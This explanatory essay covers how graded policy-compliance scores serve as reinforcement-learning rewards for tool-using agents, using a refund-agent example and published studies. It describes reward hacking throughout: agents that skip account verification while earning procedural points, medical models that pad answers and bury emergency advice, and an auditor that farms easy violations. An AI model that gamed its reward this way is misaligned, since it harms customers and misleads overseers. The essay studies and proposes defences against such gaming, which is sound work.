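# Graded policy-compliance scores as reinforcement-learning rewards for AI agents: what they teach

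## What is a graded compliance score, and how does it become a reward?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. For example, a customer service agent might read a customer's message, look up an order, issue a refund and write back. The company that runs the agent usually gives it an operating policy, a set of written rules such as verifying the account holder before sending money, telling the customer how long the refund will take, and logging a reason code when the case closes. A graded compliance score measures how closely the agent followed those rules in one attempt at a task. An agent that followed most of the rules but broke a few gets partial credit.

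Computing such a score requires a trajectory and a checker. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. The checker decides, rule by rule, whether the trajectory broke the operating policy. An ordinary program can check some rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a checker that replays each tool call against the facts available at that moment and counts the calls it would have rejected. Other rules require judgement, such as whether the agent delivered bad news decently, and developers often use a second language model to check them. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) combined both methods for a T-Tech agent that now answers live customer questions about a referral programme. A language model flags ten kinds of failure, and fixed checks also look for privacy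 breaches. One rule forbids telling an invited friend how large a bonus the inviter will get. The agent's tools may display that figure, so a true answer can still break the rule.

The simplest way to turn a list of verdicts into one number is a weighted sum. Each rule gets a severity weight, and the score is the total weight of the rules kept divided by the total weight of all the rules. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the general form in *Rubrics as Rewards*, for training models on medical and scientific questions. They also note that the ordinary pass/fail reward is a special case with one criterion.

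### From score to reward

The score becomes a reward when a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model to raise it. The agent attempts a task, the checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. This repeats over thousands of attempts, and nobody has to show the agent a correct trajectory. Training strengthens any behavior that tends to raise the score, whether or not the people who wrote the rules intended it.

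A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. (The "policy" in the name means the trained model, not an operating policy.) The model makes several attempts at the same task, commonly 8 or 16, and each receives a reward. The training program then computes each attempt's advantage as (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction producing a stronger effect. Because rewards are compared only within the group, adding the same bonus to every attempt changes nothing. Each attempt also gets a single advantage for its whole trajectory, so if it contains one grave breach and nine correctly handled formalities, training makes all ten more likely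 or all ten less likely.

### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built the whole chain from written rule to trained agent. They express each rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "a citation must follow every search". A program can then check a trajectory and return the same verdict every time, with no language model as judge. Each rule, which they call a constraint, has a positive weight, and the compliance score is

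C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints / total weight of constraints)

so a flawless trajectory scores 1 and a trajectory that violates everything scores 0.

There is a good reason to score procedure separately from answers. On their benchmark the large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no extra training, answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of its tool calls. The constraints fall into six layers:

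| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the prescribed branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | Inputs stated in the task reached the right tool | 1.5 |
| Overall sequence | The tool calls came in the required order from start to finish | 4 |
| Pairwise order | One particular call came before another | 3 |
| Call counts | The agent called each tool the required number of times, and forbidden tools never | 3 |
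| Exact arguments | Every input was right, including values computed along the way | 1 |

Elkoussy and Perez chose unequal weights to keep the score informative when errors spread. In a chain of calculations, one early mistake makes the later inputs wrong too, and under equal weights it could bring the score of an otherwise orderly trajectory close to zero. They therefore gave exact arguments the lowest weight, while overall sequence, pairwise order and call counts together make up about 73% of the total. The weights do not measure harm. The tools in this setting do integer arithmetic, so a skipped call hurts nobody.

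For training, compliance makes up half of a larger sum:

reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer correctness + 0.25 × closeness to the reference trace

Answer correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Closeness compares the agent's tool calls with those of a model solution. Each missing, extra or wrong call adds 1 to a distance d, a right call with wrong inputs adds 0.5, and the closeness score is e to the power −d. An agent that makes one call with wrong inputs and one extra call has a distance of 1.5 and a closeness score of 0.22. A right answer adds half as much to the total as a full compliance score, so even with this reward an agent can make up for breaking procedure by scoring well on the other terms.

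Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples, with 16 attempts per example. Each example needed a handful of tool calls. They kept two procedural patterns out of training and tested the model on 39 tasks built from them. On these tasks, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy rose by about the same amount on another 39 tasks with familiar patterns but unfamiliar tool names, which is evidence that the model had not merely memorised the order of tool names.

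The samples are small, though a rise from 3 correct answers to 18 out of 39 is hard to attribute to chance. The study covers only one model, and the improvement can't be credited to the compliance score alone because the reward has two other terms. The average score of 0.803 also doesn't show which rules the trained agent still broke, though this hardly matters for arithmetic tools.

### Why developers want partial credit

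A developer could skip the weights and give a reward of 1 for keeping every rule and 0 otherwise, but a weak agent would almost never earn the 1. An agent that keeps each of ten rules 80% of the time, independently, produces a flawless trajectory only about 11% of the time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) works through nearly the same case. With a 10% success rate and eight attempts per task, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. Every reward and every advantage in such a group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. These groups are most common on the tasks where the agent most needs to improve. If it keeps each of the ten rules only half the time, all eight attempts fail in more than 99% of groups.

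Partial credit makes many of these groups usable for training, because eight failed attempts usually fail by different amounts and training can push towards the least bad of them. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard measured this on a model that rewrites search queries. Only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward under a pass/fail reward, compared with 44% under their graded reward. Search results improved much less, by at most 6% on their main measure of whether the right document came up.

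Strong agents have a similar problem, because a group in which every attempt succeeds is as uninformative as one in which every attempt fails. *PAPO* (2026) reports that under a pass/fail reward, the share of attempts with zero advantage grew from about 40% to 69% during training, while accuracy levelled off.

Pass/fail rewards also give different failures the same score. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), a paper on an assistant for financial advisers, gives three examples of bad trajectories: the agent picks the wrong tool, picks the right tool but garbles the inputs, or breaks a financial regulation. All three score zero, so the agent can't learn from the reward which is worst.

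The most direct evidence on agent safety comes from *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which uses a graded reward that combines checks on the choice of tools, the inputs, the reply to the user and helpfulness. Training on this reward cut Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Two coarser rewards, one built from a few simple rules and one from a safety model's yes-or-no verdict, cut it to 24.2% and 26.0%. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the graded reward's lead over the better of the two shrank to 1.6 points. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse rewards ruined the model's ability to call tools. These results are decent evidence for richer feedback but weaker evidence for partial credit itself, because the graded reward also checked more things and imposed a fixed penalty on any dimension where the agent broke a criterion marked as non-negotiable.

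After training, the AgentLTL model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez note that the compliance score cannot guide an agent that is unable to produce even a partial trace.

*MATCH* (2026), a method for teaching models to call tools, addresses another problem with plain additive rewards, which give an agent credit for filling in the inputs even when it has called the wrong tool. *MATCH* withholds that credit until the agent picks the right tool. The problem is more serious when the mistaken step sends somebody's money away than when it is a wrong tool call in an exercise.

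### The refund agent

Suppose a refund agent has ten rules. The one serious rule, which has weight 5, is to verify the account holder before sending money. The other nine are procedural, such as logging the reason code or quoting the refund period, and have weight 1 each, so the weights total 14. A violation is serious here if the agent cannot undo its harm by keeping other rules. Money sent to an impostor is probably gone even if the paperwork is complete, whereas somebody can add a missing reason code the next morning.

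In trajectory S, the agent skips verification but follows every other rule. In trajectory P, it verifies the account holder but misses six of the procedural rules.

| Trajectory | Account holder verified | Procedural rules kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | No | 9 of 9 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| P | Yes | 3 of 9 | (5 + 3)/14 = 8/14 = 0.57 |

S scores higher. Verification counts five times as much as any other rule, and whoever set the weights may well have thought that was enough to prevent this, but nine procedural passes add up to more than five. An all-or-nothing score would give both trajectories zero, so the wrong ranking comes from the partial credit.

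The effect of these scores in GRPO depends on the other attempts in the group. If half the attempts look like S and half like P, S gets an advantage of +1 and P gets −1, so training makes the agent more likely to skip verification. The two scores differ by only one fourteenth, but GRPO enlarges the gap by dividing by the standard deviation, a step that Stoianov and colleagues leave out. In a group of one S, one P and one flawless attempt, the flawless attempt gets +1.40, S gets −0.51 and P gets −0.89. Training now discourages both faulty trajectories, but it still discourages P, the honest muddle, more than S, the well-documented breach. The wrong ranking therefore does most damage where flawless attempts are rare, and those are the tasks for which developers wanted partial credit.

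The refund numbers are made up, but published rewards allow similar trades. In one version of their reward, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so four optional points outweigh an essential one. They note that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". At T-Tech, restricted disclosures and mandatory rules carry the highest weight, 0.5 on a scale that starts at 0.1. A single such breach, with nothing else wrong, reduces the reward by 30%, and no combination of rule violations reduces it by more than 60%. But a reward that permits a bad trade does not guarantee that the agent will find it or gain from it. The T-Tech agent has done well in service, where expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments.

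Developers have three main ways to put the refund rules in the right order. With a weighted sum, they can keep the scheme above but raise the weight on verification until it outweighs any number of procedural passes, much as Liu set a penalty of 10 for breaking a regulation against at most 3 points for everything else. A lexicographic order compares trajectories on serious violations first and uses the procedural rules only to break ties. Its usual rough substitute is a veto, which removes all positive reward from any trajectory containing a named violation. A cost threshold takes serious violations out of the score, sets a limit on them, usually on their expected amount, and has the agent maximize reward within that limit.

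## When does a weighted sum make a serious violation pay?

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes all gains under a weighted sum as "mutually compensatory". Whether a serious violation raises the total reward therefore depends on how much the rest of the score can offset its penalty, and a developer can calculate this before training.

### The ordering test

A weighted sum usually ranks the right trajectory first. If every weight is positive and the score covers only the rules, no trajectory can outscore a flawless one. In the refund example, that would hold even if verification had a weight of 0.1. A serious violation becomes attractive when the agent can't manage flawless work, perhaps because the caller has lost their security code or the model isn't good enough yet. The agent then falls back on the highest-scoring conduct it can achieve.

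Once training has pushed the agent to the highest-scoring conduct it can manage, a score is safe only if the highest-scoring trajectory with a serious violation ranks below the trajectories the company would accept instead. A developer who looks only at typical violations will think the weights are fine, because a typical trajectory that skips verification may also botch the paperwork and score badly.

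In the refund example, the best violating trajectory is S, which skips verification, keeps all nine procedural rules and scores 9 points. A trajectory that verifies the account holder and keeps m of the nine rules scores 5 + m, so it beats S if m is at least 5, ties at 4 and loses at 3 or fewer. A weight of 5 on verification is therefore enough for a company that only accepts work that keeps at least five of the rules. But most companies would presumably rather see all nine rules broken than pay an impostor. For them, a trajectory that verifies the account holder and breaks all nine rules has to beat S. Its score is W, the weight on verification, so W must be above 9.

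For binary rules, the general condition, called the dominance condition here, is that each serious rule must weigh more than all the procedural rules combined. Otherwise some trajectory with a serious violation outranks some trajectory without one. The weights grow quickly if the developer wants several levels of severity, because each rule must outweigh all the rules at lower levels combined. With nine rules per level, the weights run 1, 10, 100 and so on.

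Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) arrive at much the same condition using a cleaning robot as an example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, but the robot earns one point per room. This simplification does no harm, because the attic and bedroom together are worth more to the owner than the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 3, the robot would still earn more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, but the owner would prefer a clean kitchen.

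Published weights often fall far short of the condition. Gunjal and colleagues write that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as style. But their rubrics of 7 to 20 items include a middle grade of "important" items weighted at 0.7, and any two of these outweigh an essential item.

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each of twenty operating rules for a simulated flight-booking assistant a weight of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The six critical rules, which include getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, each have a weight of 4. The other fourteen weights add up to 20. The paper uses these weights to reward an auditor that looks for violations, and they are fine for that purpose. A developer who used them to train the assistant would have to raise each critical weight from 4 to more than 20, so that gains on the other fourteen rules could never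 outweigh a critical violation.

### Rules added later

A weight of 10 satisfies the condition in the refund example as it stands, but operating policies grow. One person adds a disclosure after a complaint, another adds a survey invitation, and each new rule seems too trivial to justify revisiting the weights.

If verification has a weight of 10 and each formality has a weight of 1, a verified trajectory can miss up to nine formalities and still outscore an unverified one that misses none. Nine is all of the formalities if there are nine, but less than a quarter of them if there are forty. With forty, an unverified trajectory that keeps them all scores 40/50, or 0.80, while a verified one that misses eleven scores 39/50, or 0.78. Going from nine formalities to forty cuts verification's share of the total weight from 53% to 20%, even though its own weight is still 10.

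The repair is easy if every task uses the same list of rules, because the serious weight can be recomputed whenever the list changes. It is harder when the list differs from task to task, because the same severity weight gives much less protection in a task with many rules than in one with few. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking work, divides by the total weight of the criteria that apply to the attempt. Elkoussy and Perez generate a new set of constraints for every task, and in one of their examples the weights total 46.5. Breaking a single branching constraint, which has weight 2, removes about 4% of that total.

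### Passes that an agent can earn again

The compliance scores so far count each rule once. Some rewards instead give points per event, such as one point each time the agent logs a note or reads back what the customer said. No finite weight on verification is then enough, because an unverified trajectory with enough notes will outscore an ordinary verified refund. If trajectory length is limited, a finite weight can be enough, but it can be large. If the agent can make 200 tool calls and each can earn a point, verification needs a weight above 200.

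Dividing by the total weight doesn't help if the agent can trigger more rules that are easy to satisfy. Suppose every message the agent sends must carry a disclaimer, and each message counts as one more rule with a weight of 1. If verification has a weight of 10, a trajectory that skips it but includes 990 correct disclaimers scores 990/1000, or 0.99.

One remedy is to give less credit for each repetition. *PROBE* does this for its auditor, a model that poses as a customer and tries to lead the booking assistant into breaking its rules. The auditor earns a rule's full severity the first time the assistant breaks it in a conversation, half the second time, and nothing after that. A rule of severity 4 can therefore earn it at most 6 points. The same formula would cap the refund agent's nine formalities at 13.5 points in total, so a verification weight of 14 would again outweigh all of them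 combined.

In practice, diminishing credit helped less than the arithmetic suggests. Mishra and colleagues tested auditors on 50 new scenarios and counted how many of the twenty rules each one broke at least once. With GRPO training, the auditor's coverage stayed at 55% after they introduced diminishing credit, while its raw count of violations rose from 1,090 to 1,914 per 100 conversations. Their full reward, which also penalizes invented claims and stops repetitive conversations, reached 60% coverage, or one more rule.

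They describe auditors that kept asking for nearby flights after being told there were none, drawing the same easy omissions from the assistant. They write that diminishing credit "reduces but cannot remove this incentive" because the omissions are genuine. The count also restarts with every conversation, so the auditor can earn full credit for the same easy finding each time.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed budget for written answers. Each rubric item has one point of credit, which is split among all the sentences that address it. Repetition shrinks each sentence's share until the repeated sentences count as padding, which lowers the score. Padding is a concern because 90.2% of the items in RubricHub, a widely used set of rubrics, ask for something to be present, and only 8.6% ask for something to be absent. Under such a rubric, a model that adds material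 has many more chances to raise its score than to lower it.

### A floor under the score

Capping procedural credit protects the serious rule, but setting a minimum for the whole score removes some of that protection. For its single-turn tasks, *Bank-World* subtracts 1 for every mandatory criterion the agent fails and then raises any negative result to zero. The rest of the score never exceeds 1, so one failure reduces the total to zero. That penalty is large enough to pass the ordering test, but a second failure doesn't lower the score any further.

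Suppose a refund agent under this reward pays an unverified caller. Its score is now zero, and it stays zero if the agent then reads out the account holder's home address. In a GRPO group, the attempt with one breach and the attempt with two get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the agent that stopped after the first. The 60% cap on deductions in T-Tech's reward has the same effect, since violations beyond the cap don't lower the score further.

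Smaller penalties only delay the point at which further breaches go unpenalized. If a trajectory has earned 0.9 and the penalty for each breach is 0.4, the first two breaches reduce the reward by the full amount, the third reduces it by the remaining 0.1, and the fourth has no effect because the reward is already at its floor of zero. This matters most where serious violations are common early in training, because many attempts then receive the minimum reward regardless of how bad their conduct was.

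### Another term pays for the breach

The weights inside a compliance score can satisfy the dominance condition even when the reward as a whole does not. For example, the refund rules and their original weights could supply the compliance part of the reward that Elkoussy and Perez use, which is half compliance, a quarter answer correctness and a quarter closeness to a model solution.

Skipping verification loses 5 of the 14 compliance points, which lowers the reward by 0.5 × 5/14 = 0.18. But if the caller can't find their security code, and the answer counts as right when the refund goes through, an agent that insists on the code gets only 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, while an agent that skips the check gets the full 1. That difference adds 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 to the reward, which is more than the 0.18 lost, so the violation raises the total reward even though the agent gains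 nothing on the other nine rules.

If the model solution includes the verification call, leaving it out also reduces the closeness term, because the trajectory becomes less similar to the solution. For an otherwise perfect trajectory, this lowers the reward by another 0.16, and the breach no longer increases the total reward. For a trajectory that already contains two wrong calls, it lowers the reward by only about 0.02, because closeness falls off exponentially, and the breach increases the total again. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to skip verification when its trajectory is already poor.

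Leaving closeness aside, verification would need a weight of about 24 to outweigh the nine formalities and a corrected answer together. Compliance makes up half the reward, so a single breach can lower the reward by at most 0.5, whatever the rule's weight. If the breach could raise the rest of the reward by more than that, no weight inside the compliance score would be enough to offset the gain.

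A stricter rule inside one part of the score also leaves the other parts able to make up for a violation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria so that one failure voids the credit for its whole group, but the reward still adds up the groups, so credit from one group can offset the credit lost in another.

### Effort and small risks

The dominance condition compares finished trajectories, whereas training raises the average score over many attempts, so the two can favor different behavior. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) notes that maximizing a weighted sum of the chances of keeping each rule differs from maximizing the chance of keeping them all. Suppose one strategy keeps both of two rules half the time and breaks both otherwise. Another keeps each rule 70% of the time but both together only 40% of the time. The second gets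 the higher average score under any positive weights, although it keeps both rules less often.

Averages matter for serious rules because an agent can follow a rule with more or less care. It can ask one security question or three, and each takes a tool call that it could have used elsewhere. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Pay for performance affects both how hard people work and which of their duties get attention. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect teaching curiosity and clear writing. A factory worker on piece rates may likewise produce more units but take less care of the machines. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker shifts attention between tasks until one more hour brings the same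 return in each.

The same reasoning applies to a refund agent with a verification weight of 10, which satisfies the dominance condition. Suppose the first security question gives an 80% chance of a proper verification, a second raises this to 95% and a third to 99%. The three questions then add 8, 1.5 and 0.4 points to the expected score. Each question takes one call, as does logging a reason code, which is worth 1 point. If calls are scarce, the agent scores highest by asking two questions and logging the code, which leaves 5% of callers not properly verified. The third question is worth more than the reason code only if the verification weight exceeds 25.

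Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI agents, because a language model has a limited number of calls and a limited length of conversation even though it doesn't get tired. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. The dimension whose reward weight is lowest relative to its real importance gets no more effort than it would under the right weights, and usually less. This can happen even when the checker measures that dimension perfectly well. For example, verification is likely to get too little effort if it matters a thousand times as much as a reason code but weighs only ten times as much.

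A measured dimension whose reward weight is below its true importance gains effort if the other dimensions are even more underweighted. Wang and Huang also claim that such a dimension always loses effort, which therefore doesn't follow.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result suggests a different fix from raising the weight on serious violations. They consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure and whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. If all of these compete for the same hours, any bonus for punctuality takes time away from courtesy and detail, and the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The result assumes that the contractor will do some decent work without a bonus.

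A checker can easily confirm that a reason code exists, but it may not be able to tell a thorough identity check from a perfunctory one. If it can't, a heavier weight on verification leads to more perfunctory checks, and lowering the credit for paperwork may work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers use outright restrictions where performance is hard to measure. A company can likewise make a refund tool that won't run until verification has succeeded, and Elkoussy and Perez's rules can block some tool calls in this way.

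### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse and colleagues put the general problem into a formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two are hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which

J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

where J₁ is the expected total under one reward and J₂ the expected total under the other. In plain terms, a change of behavior exists that improves the score and makes things worse. The refund score with a weight of 5 is hackable because it ranks S above P and the company would rank them the other way round.

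Their main theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable. It applies to any set of behaviors that includes all the small variations on some behavior, which covers agents that choose their actions with some randomness, as language models normally do. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank every behavior identically or if one of them gives every behavior the same score. Considering only behaviors that score close to the maximum doesn't help, since that set contains small variations too.

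Suppose the refund agent's score gives verification a weight of 10, while verification's true value to the company is 1,000 on the same scale, and each formality is worth 1 on both. Both numbers satisfy the dominance condition, so the score ranks individual trajectories in the same order as the company would. But the rankings can differ for agents that behave differently from call to call. Consider one agent that always verifies but always forgets one reason code, and another that does all the paperwork but skips verification on 1% of calls. The first loses 1 point per call and the second loses an average of 0.1, so the second scores higher. By the company's values, the first still loses 1 but the second loses an average of 10, so the first is better. The two rankings disagree for any skipping rate between 0.1% and 10%. Expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action, so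 any two scales that weight the actions in different proportions will disagree over some range of rates.

A second theorem is more encouraging. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of behaviors, and those behaviors don't all lie on a single line, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward without being hackable. Behaviors lie on a single line if they differ only in how far they go in one direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs this second condition, which the original proof used without stating it. Without it the theorem fails, because along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so two rewards that both vary either agree completely or disagree completely.

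An agent may never find the bad behavior, even if the reward is hackable by this definition. A single wrongly ranked pair is enough to meet the definition, however small the harm and however unlikely training is to move from one behavior to the other. The pair counts even if the proxy's only error is to underrate an excellent behavior that would never have been found anyway. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorems also apply only to rewards that depend on nothing but the current situation and action, so a rule such as "verify before paying" fits only if the description of the situation includes whether verification has already happened.

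*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the behavior that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than a reference such as ordinary human behavior. In a traffic example where the proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes, the reference is typical human driving.

By this standard, the refund score with a weight of 5 is harmless as long as an agent can handle every call flawlessly, because the highest-scoring agent then does so. If some callers can't produce a security code, and paying them without verification scores higher than turning them away, the highest-scoring agent pays them. The score is then hackable if the comparison agent would have turned them away and done no worse on the other calls.

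## Do trained models in fact make this trade?

Language models trained on sums of rewards have given up what mattered most for easier points, both in medical advice and in mathematics. It is less clear whether tool-using agents do the same under an operating policy. No published experiment seems to give an agent the chance to commit one serious violation, make up the loss with procedural passes and learn from the result. The case for expecting agents to make this trade rests mostly on two studies from autumn 2026.

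### Better scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to write answers to medical questions, using GRPO for 300 steps. Each question had its own checklist of around 30 criteria. A language model checked which ones an answer met, and the reward was the usual weighted sum.

One of the questions comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 criteria, with weights totaling 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care, and 8 for repeating the patient's statement that the pain began after a car accident.

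The researchers scored the finished models on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage measures how much of a question-specific checklist the answer meets, so it resembles the training reward. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example by making an emergency referral clear. Practicing physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, which were not used in training.

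On Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell on the larger model, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The answers often still included the key decision, but in one example the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

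Two other language models compared pairs of answers without seeing any checklist. They preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision, so the physicians' criteria alone don't explain the fall.

### Pricing the trade before training

Before any training, the researchers also measured how changes to an answer affect its reward. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

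| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its main advice and gains one well-chosen medical term would score 6.4 points higher. The needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion forbade it.

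This is the refund problem with a longer list of criteria. With 30 criteria, the average one is worth about 3 points out of 100, whether it covers a hard clinical judgement or a reminder to drink water. The model can already write the reminder, so extra effort there raises the reward more reliably than effort on the judgement. A company can also run the edit test on its own compliance score with little work, by deleting the verification call from a few hundred recorded trajectories, adding some paperwork and checking whether the score rises or falls.

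### Length, checker, data and weights

The length of the answers was an obvious possible cause of the low appropriateness score. When the researchers halved the limit on response length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1.

The trained model scored lower than the untrained one whichever model graded the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, agrees with physicians on these criteria almost as well as the average physician does. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, gave the trained model 14.4 and the untrained one 33.7. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the checker used in training, showed a drop of only 8.2 points. A developer who evaluates an agent with a model from the same family as its training checker could therefore miss most of the decline.

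The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate example answers from the same collection of checklists, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. The questions and checklists evidently did no harm until they were used as an additive reward. But this control is looser than the others, because the model was copying answers that already scored well instead of searching for its own.

A KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from the untrained model, was a less useful fix because it protected the answers mainly by stopping the model from learning. At a strength of 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9 and most of the gain in coverage was gone. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 and the answers were nearly as short as the untrained model's.

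The most relevant control for severity weights tripled the weight of every criterion tagged as critical, about 13.5% of the list, and removed credit for formatting and duplicates. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, slightly worse than before. Heavier weights might still work. If the original weights were roughly equal, tripling raised the critical criteria's combined share to about 38% of the total, but each was still worth only three ordinary criteria. A typical list had around 20 ordinary criteria, so the new weights fell far short of the dominance condition.

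### Making criteria hold together

The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed only the scoring. They sorted each checklist into a few blocks and gave credit for a block only if the answer met every criterion in it. Naming one more item rarely completed a block, so it rarely earned credit. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each block as a short description and adds a failure clause, which voids the block if the answer does something like delaying urgent care. These are the main results for Qwen3-4B:

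| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in blocks | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single block | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

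When the researchers gave each ProRubric block one of four grades instead of all-or-nothing credit, appropriateness was practically the same, at 36.3, so partial credit alone did not cause the problem. None of the successful variants added up separate scores for every small item.

ProRubric still leaves the model 17 points below where it started. The researchers attribute this to the reward still adding up the blocks. In the car accident example, the block on recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it but satisfies the other three blocks still scores 0.75.

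One of their own variants counts against this explanation. It merges the whole checklist into a single block, so there are no block scores to add up, yet appropriateness was 36.9 and the answers were almost as long. In about two thirds of this variant's GRPO groups, every attempt got the same reward, so the model had less to learn from and should have stayed closer to the untrained model. That makes its low score even harder to attribute to compensation between blocks.

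A missing criterion explains part of the gap better. When the researchers added a criterion that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, ProRubric rose to 43.1. The plain weighted sum gained about as much, rising from 26.0 to 34.2. But the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain may come from training on what the test measures. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method.

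Changing how the criteria count recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost under the weighted sum, and adding the missing rule recovered another 6. The remaining 11 have no tested explanation.

### From medical advice to refunds

The medical study's setup most closely resembles an operating policy with a long list of small rules. Rules like "mention the refund period" and "read back the reference number" are easy to satisfy in the same way as naming a medical condition, and easier still for an agent that has learned the company's standard phrases.

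But the serious rule in the refund example carries much more weight than any item on these checklists. Verification has a weight of 5 out of 14, or 36% of the total, while the warning signs in the car accident case account for about 4%. A developer who gives the serious rule a third of the total has already removed some of the incentive to make this trade. The medical result applies more to a compliance score in which forty later additions have diluted the weight of verification, or one whose author never gave it extra weight.

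The medical model also failed in a different way than a refund agent would. It often included its main advice but buried it, whereas a refund agent either verifies the caller before sending the money or doesn't, and a program can check which. The medical study therefore mixes two problems. High scores on some criteria could make up for low scores on others, and the criteria didn't require clarity. An operating policy can avoid much of the second problem.

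The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general questions about appropriateness. Training on the weighted sum lowered the scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item earned 7.3 points in medicine and no detectable credit in science, where the criteria require actual derivations. Credit for naming items makes the problem worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because the science model also learned to add correct material that nobody had asked for.

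### The easier of two rewards

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem to two rewards, each worth either 0 or 1. The main reward is for what the developer cares about most, such as a correct answer, and the side reward is for something desirable but less important, such as brevity.

Their model has three behaviors. One achieves nothing. One pursues the side reward, and one pursues the main reward. The two useful behaviors have the following chances of each outcome:

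| Behavior | Both rewards | Main only | Side only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the side reward | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Pursue the main reward | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that one attempt satisfies both aims, and ρ measures how reliably the model can do the main task when the attempt doesn't satisfy both. The important difference, in the last column, is that pursuing the side reward always earns something, while pursuing the main reward can earn nothing.

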